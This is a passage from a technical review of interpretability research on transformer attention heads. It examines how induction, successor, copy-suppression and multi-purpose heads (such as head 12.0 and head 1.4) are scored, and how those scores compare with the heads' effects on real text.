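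To distinguish between the remaining two explanations, the researchers proposed checking whether suppression and copying appear at the same time in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides some evidence from Pythia models, though only on IOI prompts. Early in training, these models pick the wrong name more often than the right one. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model picked the right name only 32 per cent of the time, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. Accuracy also fell below 50 per cent in nine other training runs of the same model size.

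The cause was partly a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference, which started at −0.75, by 0.80. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name at the first mention in the information these heads read, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, so they copy whichever name is there.

At this stage, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model hardly did so, giving less than 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second mention. Transplanting the finished head's weights into the early model produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement in logit difference that the rest of training would bring, in the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. So the early model already contained the excess copying that the finished head corrects.

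This order of events fits the idea that suppression develops in response to crude copying. It doesn't rule out the overconfidence explanation, because a model that copies too readily is also overconfident about repeated words. A more direct test would track, over the course of training, how much such a head reduces loss on web text and how confident the predictions it corrects are.

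## Induction heads on random repeats, few-shot prompts and real text

Some of the copying that head 10.7 suppresses comes from induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Researchers usually identify these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, which are even less like web text than the IOI sentences because they contain no language. How well this test predicts what a head does on real text depends on both the measure and the text.

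### What the induction score measures

The usual definition of an induction head comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which requires two properties on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens rule out a simpler explanation that is possible in ordinary text, where a head might attend to an earlier word just because that word would fit well in the sentence, whether or not anything has repeated.

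Later studies often measure only the attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. Then

induction score = (1/50) × Σᵢ (attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁)

The score is an average over 1,000 sequences. A head scores 1 if it always puts all its attention on the token that followed the earlier copy. The formula does not include the head's output, so a head that attends to the right place without copying anything scores just as high.

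*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model that show how much a high score leaves open:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | What it does on meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | repeats names and phrases in a passage from *Harry Potter* |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | attends to the matching next word in an earlier sentence in another language |
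| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | attends to earlier lines of the same category |

The text for the pattern-matching head had lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. It had the highest prefix-matching score of the three heads, but it does much more than find identical tokens. The rhyme-matching head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 also matches something more abstract than a token.

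These examples were chosen because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how common such heads are. They do show that the score measures what a head is able to do. On real text, a head that can continue a random sequence may mostly do something looser, of which exact repetition is only the simplest case.

The 2022 paper also measured how much models gain from a longer context on real text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, this gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, as induction heads formed. When the researchers removed heads from small models without MLPs, they found that almost all of the gain depended on induction heads. They did not remove heads from their larger models, where the evidence was mostly correlational.

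Removing most of the other heads in the small attention-only models increased the measured gain from context. The researchers attribute this to some tokens being predictable either from context or in other ways, so that damage to the other ways leaves more for context to contribute. A model can therefore get worse overall and still score higher on this measure.

### How much the standard account explains on OpenWebText

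In the standard account, an induction head relies on a previous-token head, as in the IOI circuit. If "Dursley" appears twice and consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the previous-token head marks the first "ley" as following "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to that "ley" and copies it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this account on web text in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022). The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as the previous-token head. They then ran the model on OpenWebText, but replaced any information reaching the induction heads that the account implies is irrelevant with information from another, random text. If the account is right, this should not hurt the model's performance.

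They scored only predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because a simple induction rule predicts what comes after them better than word-pair statistics do. On these predictions, giving the two induction heads nothing but information from the other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The result for each hypothesis is the share of this increase that it avoids:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160)

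The standard account recovered 35 per cent, and its parts each recovered more when tested separately. The claim that the heads copy only the attended token itself recovered 90 per cent, the claim that they find that token only through the previous-token head recovered 79 per cent, and the claim that they search using only the current token recovered 51 per cent.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also at Redwood Research, ran a similar series of tests on a model of the same design, with the same three heads. They scored every token in the first 300 tokens of 100,000 OpenWebText texts. They also measured the size of the change in loss at each token regardless of direction, so that errors could not cancel. The hypotheses in the two studies correspond only roughly:

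| Information the induction heads may use | Selected tokens, average loss | All tokens, size of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% | 28.2% |
| Also what other first-layer heads pass on about the current or previous token | 62% | 48.6% |
| Also the last three tokens | 76% | 55.2% |
| Also a more exact account of the first-layer heads | 86 to 91% | not tested |
| Last three tokens, plus paths for a second kind of copying | not tested | 73.5% |

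The figures in the last column are lower, as expected with a broader set of tokens and a stricter measure. The 2022 study notes that its figures also fall when it scores all tokens. Because the two studies differ in both the tokens scored and the measure used, the table can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

The 28.2 per cent understates how much of these heads' work is induction, because the next two rows also describe induction, by more complicated routes. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads have evidently learned to use. The three-token window lets the induction heads match a longer sequence, such as "D urs" instead of "urs" alone. The improvements up to this point correct the account of how the heads perform induction and do not add another function.

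The last row is different. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for the tokens where their three-token hypothesis failed and found many names that had appeared before, such as "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") and "Newport" in an article about a musician. They propose that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, where it attends to earlier words that tend to recur, whatever the current token is, and makes the model more likely to predict them. On other texts, the head repeatedly attends to words like "Brazil" and "UFC", which fits this proposal. Allowing for parroting raised the explained share by 18.3 percentage points.

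Part of that rise could come from other uses of the added paths, since a hypothesis that lets more information through will usually explain more. But results on smaller sets of tokens support the parroting idea. The paper reports that the three-token hypothesis explained about 76 per cent of the effect on tokens where induction tends to help, but only about 46 per cent on less common words that had already appeared in the text. The figures for the full set are less reliable because the paper gives the baseline effect as 0.702 in one place and 0.432 in another, so the order of the hypotheses is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

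A standard induction score would not detect parroting, because it counts only attention to the token after the match. Induction can also worsen predictions on web text. One article mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk", and weakening induction improves its prediction of "Jazz".

### Two induction heads in the same layer

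The importance of longer matches in that small model raises a problem for the score. In the second copy of a 50-token sequence, the first token matches a single earlier token, but each of the other 49 completes a match of at least two tokens. A head that ignores single-token matches could therefore score nearly as high as one that responds to them.

GPT-2 small has such a head. Researchers surveying all 144 of its heads investigated why layer 5 contains two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. Both attend to the correct position on repeated random tokens, and 5.5 also belongs to the IOI circuit. Their sparse autoencoder features suggested a difference. Each head has a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. In the strongest example for 5.1, the four tokens before the hyphen matched an earlier passage, while for 5.5 only one did.

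The researchers then tested the difference without the autoencoders, using random sequences in which they controlled the length of the match. Both heads attended more to the expected token as the match grew, but 5.1's attention rose much more sharply once the match reached two tokens. Its direct contribution to the correct next token also jumped at that point, while 5.5's stayed fairly constant.

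They also took a random sample of the model's training text and kept the positions where the heads attended to something other than the start of the text. There, head 5.1 responded mostly to longer matches and 5.5 mostly to single-token ones. They then took long matches from the training text and altered the earlier tokens so that only one still matched. The average induction score of 5.1 fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while 5.5 still scored about 0.45.

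The two heads respond to different situations on real text, although they get the same label in a test on repeated sequences. A single-token match is weak evidence of what comes next, since a common word like "the" has many earlier copies with different continuations. A head that requires two or more matching tokens will act less often but will probably be right more often. The experiments did not measure how much either head lowers the loss on web text, so they do not show which one matters more there.

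### Function vector heads and few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt gives a model several worked examples of a task and then a new case to complete. Many researchers thought induction heads were the main mechanism behind models' ability to complete the new case, partly because of the 2022 paper. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another kind of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

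The alternative is the function vector head, which carries a summary of the task. If the examples pair words with their opposites, its output represents something like "give the opposite", whatever the next word is. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the average into the model's run on the shuffled prompts:

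function vector score = (output for the right answer with the average inserted) − (output for the right answer without it)

A high score means the head's average output can partly replace the missing examples. In most of the models, adding the combined average outputs of the highest-scoring heads restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads and function vector heads as the top 2 per cent of heads on the corresponding score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The scores were still related, since a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

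Because of this relation, researchers who remove the 200 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia-6.9B will probably also remove many of its function vector heads, which are about 20 of its 1,024 heads (the top 2 per cent). Any loss of accuracy could then come from those heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion, in which they removed heads by either induction score or function vector score but skipped the top 2 per cent by the other score.

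They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads. Without exclusion, removing induction heads or function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and function vector heads mattered more than induction heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

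Exclusion is only a partial control because it protects just the top 2 per cent of induction heads. Heads at the 95th percentile for induction can still be among the function vector heads that the researchers remove. The comparison also favours function vector heads because their score measures how much they help with right answers on few-shot prompts, which is close to the final test even though the tasks are new. The induction score measures attention on random tokens, so it would be surprising if it predicted few-shot accuracy equally well.

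The scores also don't reflect how the heads' importance changes from one model to the next. Induction scores were broadly similar in small and large models, but removing induction heads affected few-shot accuracy less as the models grew. Function vector scores also had no clear trend with size, but removing function vector heads had a larger effect in larger models.

Yin and Steinhardt then measured the gain from context on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a broad collection that includes web pages, books and code. Like the 2022 paper, they compared the loss at tokens 50 and 500. This time, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gain more than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

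It is tempting to conclude that function vector heads work on few-shot prompts and induction heads on real text. But the experiment changed the text and the measure together:

| | Few-shot prompts | Text from the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | function vector heads matter more | not compared |
| Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500 | not compared | induction heads matter more above 345 million parameters |

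Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference mainly to the measure and conclude that few-shot accuracy and the gain from context are very different. This is plausible, since a function vector head that helped equally at tokens 50 and 500 would not affect the gain, however much it lowered the loss on the Pile. Filling in the two empty cells, or just reporting the change in average loss on the Pile, would help separate the effect of the text from that of the measure.

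A head's score can also change during training. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt think these heads probably switched from induction to a more effective mechanism. They also consider that the heads may still perform induction alongside other functions that draw their attention elsewhere. As evidence against this, they cite the damage from removing function vector heads with low induction scores. The damage is evidence that function vector heads do not need induction, but it doesn't show what the heads with declining scores do on ordinary text. Testing those heads on real repeats would show this.

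### Raising the score through training

If a high induction score meant that a head was important, training that raises the score should make induction heads more important. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some models only on the Pile and others on the Pile with short synthetic passages mixed in. Each passage consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a synthetic passage preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size were trained with the same amount of compute.

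The added passages reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text. When Sabry and Belz removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, few-shot performance fell more than when they removed random heads. The largest relative drop occurred in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the synthetic passages spread induction over more heads, so the model depends less on any one of them.

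The synthetic passages are almost identical to the sequences used to compute induction scores, so training on them partly taught the models to score well. The higher scores are therefore less surprising, and they illustrate how a score can rise without a matching rise in importance. The harm from removing induction heads does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because these models have at most 1 billion parameters and some of the removed heads may also have been function vector heads.

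### From synthetic sequences to OpenWebText

A more direct check is to choose heads on synthetic sequences and remove them on natural text. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, did this with OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token. The synthetic sequences were 256 tokens long and contained a random pair, "A B", then filler, then "A" again. Xu scored each head by its selectivity:

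selectivity = (attention from the second A to B) / (attention B would get if the head attended evenly to all other positions)

A head counted as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50. With 256 tokens, this means B receives about 20 per cent of the head's attention. Since each sequence repeats a single pair instead of a long passage, this test probably favours heads like 5.5 over heads like 5.1.

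Four of OLMoE's 256 heads qualified: 5.10, 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14. Zeroing them reduced the model's accuracy on the synthetic sequences from 4.8 per cent to zero. Zeroing four random heads in the same layers reduced it to 1.3 per cent, so the chosen heads had only 1.4 times the effect of the random ones. The model also rarely predicted B even with all its heads intact, so it evidently does not readily copy on these sequences.

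The contrast was much larger on OpenWebText, where removing the four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing matched random heads, and reduced the score of the right token 13.5 times as much. Xu had found these induction heads in Pythia-410M using synthetic sequences, so their effect on natural text is good evidence that the synthetic test finds heads that do more than respond to sequences of random tokens.

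The size of the ratios is less certain because it depends on which random heads are used for comparison. Xu checked this on the synthetic sequences, using larger groups of heads chosen with a lower threshold. In OLMoE, accuracy ranged from 3.85 to 15.6 per cent after removing each of eight random groups, and removing random heads sometimes tripled accuracy. In Pythia-1B, the range was 0.65 to 28.3 per cent. Repeating the OpenWebText comparison with many random groups would show whether the ratios of 7.5 and 13.5 are typical.

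Xu concludes that the heads found on synthetic sequences are the ones that perform induction on real text. But the OpenWebText test covers every position where the next token has already appeared somewhere in the text. Induction also requires the current token to have come just before that earlier copy. If a text contains "the council" and later "near the river", the second "the" counts as a repeat even if "near" has not appeared before. A name mover or a head that repeats frequent names would also do well on these positions. The result therefore shows that the four heads help to predict repeated tokens, most likely in part through induction.

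The test also leaves out all positions where the next token is new to the text. Xu measured the effect on the pattern in the earlier formula for a head's overall effect, but not the average effect everywhere else. The four heads could have another role at those positions, or do nothing useful there. To find out how much of their effect comes from induction, one could zero them on all of OpenWebText and split the change in loss between exact induction matches, other repeated tokens and new tokens.

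## Two heads with several jobs: the successor head and head 1.4

*Successor Heads* measured how much head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B reduces loss on ordinary text from the Pile, and divided that reduction among types of prediction. The head maps an item in an ordered list to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", which the paper calls succession. Succession accounted for the largest share of the reduction, but less than half of it.

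Researchers took a different approach to head 1.4 of a much smaller model. On a narrow task about Python code, they found that the head did two different things, and a survey of its attention on training text suggested that it did more. They then wrote new templates to test three of its behaviours.

### The successor score

The work on successor heads grew out of a template task. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". Two heads, one of them head 9.1, were responsible for most of this behavior, and the finding also held for months and numbers. If a head can move one step along any ordered list, this should be visible in its weights, regardless of the sentence around the list.

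*Successor Heads* therefore starts from eight lists of ordered tokens: numerals, number words, words like "first" and "second", days, months, shortened days, shortened months, and letters. For each token t, the researchers calculated what a head would contribute to the output if it attended only to t:

scores for t = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t)

W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP, W_OV is the head's OV matrix, and W_U turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The paper's name for this chain is the effective OV circuit. Wang and colleagues had used nearly the same calculation to test whether name movers copy. Here, a token passes if its successor gets the highest score, and

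successor score = tokens that pass / tokens tested

A successor head is one that scores above one half. The researchers found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Two Anthropic researchers repeated the test on an 18-layer model and reported the results in *Circuits Updates* (2024). The best head ranked the successor first among the listed tokens about 80 per cent of the time, and the second-best head did so about 60 per cent of the time. Given "1", for example, the best head raised "2" most, but it also raised "second" and "February", which hold the same place in other lists, and later numbers such as "3" and "4". It nearly always lowered the tokens that came earlier in the same list.

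This pattern fits a finding in *Successor Heads* that a token's vector is roughly the sum of two parts, one for its position in a list and one for the list it belongs to. A single matrix can then handle days, months and numbers by advancing the position by one and leaving the list part unchanged.

### Whether a high score means the head does the job

The successor score leaves out the QK circuit, so it can't show whether the head ever attends to a day or a number. The Anthropic researchers add that a head's output may be too small to matter, or its effects through later layers may be larger and unrelated to succession.

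They therefore ran the model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and mean-ablated one head at a time. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth by their effect on the right answer. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. These earlier heads may help the successor heads find the right token, or they may act through later MLPs. A score based on what a head writes directly to the output would not capture either role.

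Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of score to 20 relations, such as country to capital, in six models. They compared the scores with what the heads wrote on prompts like "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for country to capital. For word to last letter, it was 0.36, compared with 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself. They conclude that some heads may switch to another operation depending on the context.

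One of their relations maps a year to the following year, which is a form of succession. In one model, zeroing the heads with the highest scores for this relation reduced accuracy from 92 per cent to zero, while zeroing random heads left it at 87 per cent. Because they removed up to 150 heads at a time, the result shows only that the task needs the group of heads they identified from the weights. Their cut-off was also much looser than the one in *Successor Heads*. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right token was among its top 10 (top 25 in the Llama models) for 15 per cent of the pairs.

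Identifying successor heads by their attention works less well. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used short sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, and in each of three models chose the five heads that attended most selectively to the latest item. In Pythia-1B, removing these heads lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, but removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by only 2 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 21 and removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 58. Pythia's top candidate put 91 per cent of its attention on the item before the latest one, so it was probably not a successor head.

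Xu did not use the successor score, so these results are little evidence against it. The study also warrants some caution because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57 per cent of the IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent. The gap suggests that the prompts were set up differently.

### Head 12.0 on the Pile

To see what a successor head does on natural text, the researchers behind *Successor Heads* took 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, about 65,000 predictions. At each one, they mean-ablated the direct effect of head 12.0. They then picked out the positions where the head matters in two ways:

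- **Loss-reducing cases** are the positions where removing the head's direct effect raises the loss. The researchers added up how much loss the head saved at these positions.
- **Winning cases** are the positions where removing head 12.0 hurts the right prediction more than removing any other head in the model. Here they counted positions.

They identified four behaviours from reading such cases and wrote a rule for each to sort all the positions automatically. The rules compare the token that actually came next with the tokens the head attended to most.

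| Behaviour | Rule for the next token | Example that fits | Share of loss saved | Share of winning cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | successor of one of the five most-attended tokens | attends to "Monday", next is "Tuesday" | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Copying | same as one of the five most-attended tokens | attends to "Paris", next is "Paris" | 11.7% | negligible |
| Acronym | an acronym ending in the first letter of the most-attended token | attends to "Defense", next is "OSD" | 10.8% | 23.8% |
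| Greater-than | later in an ordered list than one of the five most-attended tokens, but not its successor | attends to "first", next is "third" | 10.5% | 18.9% |
| Other | fits none of the rules | | 28.7% | 14.0% |

Copying accounts for slightly more of head 12.0's loss reduction than acronyms do, yet it hardly appears among the positions where 12.0 is the model's most important head. Someone who looked only at those positions would conclude that 12.0 does not copy. Copying is probably rare there because many heads copy, and when a word repeats, some other head usually contributes more than 12.0 does. Fewer heads may help with acronyms, so 12.0 is more often the most important head for them.

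### Largest share, less than half

Succession is the predominant behaviour of head 12.0 in the sense that it is the largest category. It reduces loss by more than three times as much as copying, the next largest named behaviour. Even if the whole "other" category were a single fifth behaviour, succession would still be ahead, by 38.2 to 28.7 per cent.

But the rules do not support the claim that succession is most of what the head does, though "predominant" can easily be read that way. The other three behaviours and the unexplained cases account for 61.8 per cent of the loss saved. Succession would pass one half only if a good part of the unexplained loss were succession that the rule missed. The rule could have missed some, since Roman numerals and Greek letters are not on the eight lists. If all the unexplained loss were succession, its share would be 66.9 per cent.

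The boundary between succession and greater-than matters just as much. Together they make up 48.7 per cent of the loss saved and 62.3 per cent of the winning cases, so whether moving forward along a list is most of what the head does depends on the measure. There is some reason to combine them, because the best successor head in Anthropic's model raised the scores of all later items in a list, not only the next one, and lowered those of earlier items. If head 12.0 does the same, attending to "first" would make "third" somewhat more likely without a separate greater-than mechanism.

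The other rules can also put a case in the wrong category. They check only whether the right answer has a certain relation to tokens the head attended to, not what the head wrote. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the start of a text still has five most-attended tokens, four of them with almost no weight. Just before another "3" in a numbered list, the head may attend to both an earlier "2" and an earlier "3". This fits both succession and copying, but the shares add up to 100 per cent, so the case can't count in full towards both.

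Both columns also leave out the positions where the head makes the prediction worse. If head 12.0 often predicted another item after a list had ended, the harm would reduce succession's contribution to the head's overall effect without changing the 38.2 per cent. The omitted harm could be substantial, since head 10.7 of GPT-2 small made almost as many predictions worse as better. The 38.2 per cent is also not comparable with McDougall and colleagues' 76.9 per cent for copy suppression, because nobody has restricted head 12.0 to succession and measured how much of its effect remains.

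The number of jobs a head has depends partly on how finely researchers divide them. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite the successor head's four behaviours as evidence that a single head can hold several unrelated units of computation. They trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M that uses about 6,000 small units instead of 12 heads. Each unit can write in only one direction, and only 64 are active at any token.

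Among these units, He and colleagues found one that attends to the previous number and predicts the next, and others that complete abbreviations in brackets, so succession and acronyms can be separate operations. This doesn't show that the replacement split up one head that did both, because a layer has 12 heads and they studied a different model from the one that contains head 12.0. About a quarter of the units drew on several heads. The same method also divided induction into separate units for last names, for abbreviations and for words after "and" or "with", so it would probably divide the four behaviours of head 12.0 into dozens.

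*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues against sorting heads into named types, partly for this reason. The objection seems right when a name is meant to describe everything a head does, but "successor head" still usefully identifies the operation that makes this head unusual.

### Head 1.4 in the docstring circuit

Head 1.4 belongs to a four-layer model with no MLPs, trained on web text and Python code. Researchers chose the model for a task about docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. In one common style, each line of a docstring starts with ":param" and the name of the next argument. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has covered the first two, the next name should be "files".

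The model could partly solve the task by counting lines or by avoiding names it had already used, so the researchers added extra arguments to the function's definition to make these shortcuts fail. On these harder prompts, the model picked the right name 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random choice among the names.

They then replaced activations with those from prompts that had different argument names, one head and one position at a time. Head 1.4 mattered at two positions, and did something different at each:

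- In the definition, at the comma after "size", it attended to "size" and the tokens around it, much like a previous-token head. Another head passed this information on to "files".
- In the docstring, at the latest "param", it attended to "size", because "size" had followed an earlier "param". This is what an induction head does.

Two heads in the last layer used both pieces of information to find "files" and copy it to the output. Scoring each position separately was necessary to distinguish head 1.4's two jobs. A single score over the whole prompt would have combined them, and researchers who looked only at the last position would have called it an induction head.

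To find out what makes the head switch, the researchers built short sequences of a chosen token, three random words and the chosen token again. At the final token, an induction head should attend to the first random word, and a previous-token head should attend to the third. When the chosen token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and a few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which the researchers took to mean that it was inactive.

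The head's behaviour depends on more than the current token. When an equals sign came just before the final comma, the head seemed to switch back to induction. This may help with definitions that contain default values, such as "size=None, files=".

### Five million rows of attention

These results came from one kind of prompt, so in a follow-up study, researchers looked at what the head does across the model's training data. They drew 5,000 random prompts from the web text and code the model was trained on, and recorded about 5 million rows of attention. A row is the set of attention weights from one position to all the positions it can attend to. The researchers assigned a row to a simple behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the row's attention.

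The head most often attended to the few tokens just before the current one. Inactive rows, where it attended to the markers for the start and end of a text, were the second most common, and unclassified rows were third. A mixture of induction and attention to previous tokens had its own category.

The rules failed to classify about 87 per cent of rows at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, which are common in code. When the researchers read examples, they noticed that the head often attended from such a token to an earlier line break with a bigger indentation. They believe this accounts for most of the unclassified rows at these two tokens, but they did not write a rule to count how often it happens. In a few other examples, the head seemed to attend to recent arithmetic operations.

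An unclassified row doesn't necessarily mean the head has another job. If the head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the previous few tokens and scatters the rest, the row misses the threshold even though the head's main behaviour is clear. A lower threshold would have left fewer rows unclassified, but it would also have hidden mixtures. The percentages also measure only where the head attends, not how much any of these behaviours changes the model's predictions.

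### Three templates from the survey

The researchers therefore built a template for each of three behaviours, modelled on code in the training data. Each prompt had one position where head 1.4 should show the behaviour and where they considered the next token obvious. At that position, they made the head attend only to the start marker. This disrupts the model less than setting the head's output to zero, because the head writes roughly what it writes whenever it is inactive, which later layers often receive.

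| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Average probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Attending to previous tokens looks like the least important of the head's three jobs when measured by accuracy, but it has the largest drop in probability, at 0.47, compared with 0.44 for indentation and 0.19 for induction. On the previous-token prompts, the right token starts so far ahead that it often stays first even after losing more than half its probability. The ranking of the head's jobs therefore depends on the measure, even when the head, the text and the replacement are fixed.

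The researchers also repeated the intervention at every other position. On the induction prompts, this never lowered the probability by more than 5 percentage points, and on the other two templates the effects were negligible. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites head 1.4 to show that ablation can reveal that a head is important without revealing its function. That is true when a head is removed everywhere at once, but changing its attention at one position, on prompts where only one behaviour occurs there, can separate its functions quite well.

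The researchers did not repeat these tests on other heads, so it isn't clear whether head 1.4 is unusual or whether this small model has several heads whose loss would hurt its performance as much. They also did not measure how often situations like those in the templates occur in the training data.

The researchers suggest that using one head for several purposes saves parameters. If so, larger models, which have more heads, should need to combine fewer jobs in each. The evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states that combining jobs appears to become more of a problem with scale, because larger models give each head more functions. But Elhelo and Geva found that the smaller models in their set tended to put more relations on a single head.

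Hayes and colleagues also favour the view that heads specialise in larger models, because their programs matched attention better as models grew, from an average of 69 per cent in GPT-2 small to 74 per cent in TinyLlama and 79 per cent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But the increase could instead come from heads that attend mainly to the first token, since programs can easily score well on them. Xu reports that these make up 43 to 78 per cent of all heads in models of about 1 billion parameters. The weight-based result is better evidence because it does not have this problem, though it covers only relations between pairs of single tokens.

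### From a list to text, and from text to templates

The study of head 12.0 started with an operation, searched the weights for heads that perform it, and then examined what one of those heads does on the Pile. Searching a whole model this way takes little compute, and the later test on text can reveal jobs that nobody had listed, such as acronyms, which nothing in the eight lists would have suggested.

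The lists still affect the result. The researchers picked head 12.0 because it is good at succession, so it is less surprising that succession was its largest job. The result doesn't show that successor heads do most of the succession on natural text, since a head that contributes through later layers could do a lot of it and still score low. It also comes from one head, and Anthropic left open whether the heads in its model work on numbered lists, on years or on prose such as "The next day, Tuesday". A small sample of text can also miss rare behaviours. In about 65,000 predictions, a behaviour that occurs on average once in 100,000 tokens has roughly an even chance of not appearing.

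For head 1.4, the survey of training text came before the new templates. Because the survey wasn't restricted to one operation, it could reveal patterns few people would have thought to look for, such as attention to a bigger indentation. But it could count only patterns that someone had already described. The indentation pattern first appeared as a large block of failures, and evidence of other jobs may remain in the unclassified rows. The survey also relied on attention alone, which can't show whether a head that attends to "Monday" copies it or turns it into "Tuesday".

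The templates then showed that three of the patterns affect predictions, but each was again tested in only a few sentence frames. For head 12.0, the researchers measured effect and frequency together by recording the change in loss on unselected text. For head 1.4, they know roughly how often the head attends in certain ways across 5 million positions, and how much three behaviours matter on 220 prompts chosen to need them. Multiplying these figures would be misleading, because most rows of attention to previous tokens probably come from places where the next token depends on that attention far less. Deactivating the head throughout the 5,000 training prompts and sorting the change in loss by row type would give its jobs the same kind of shares as those of head 12.0. It would also show how much of the head's effect comes from the rows that the rules left unclassified.

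## Heads found through multiple-choice and line-width tasks in larger models

Head 1.4 is in a four-layer model. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in which Lieberum and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. The evidence about heads in Chinchilla and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly concerns where they attend and what information they use. It doesn't include a breakdown of a head's effect on ordinary text like the one for head 12.0.

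### The correct letter heads of Chinchilla

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Lieberum and colleagues kept six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the model only has to supply a letter.

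The study examines how a model gets from an answer to its letter, which is a separate skill from knowing the answer. On the standard version of the benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model scored 26 per cent, about chance, when it had to name the letter, but 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter model named the correct letter 68 per cent of the time.

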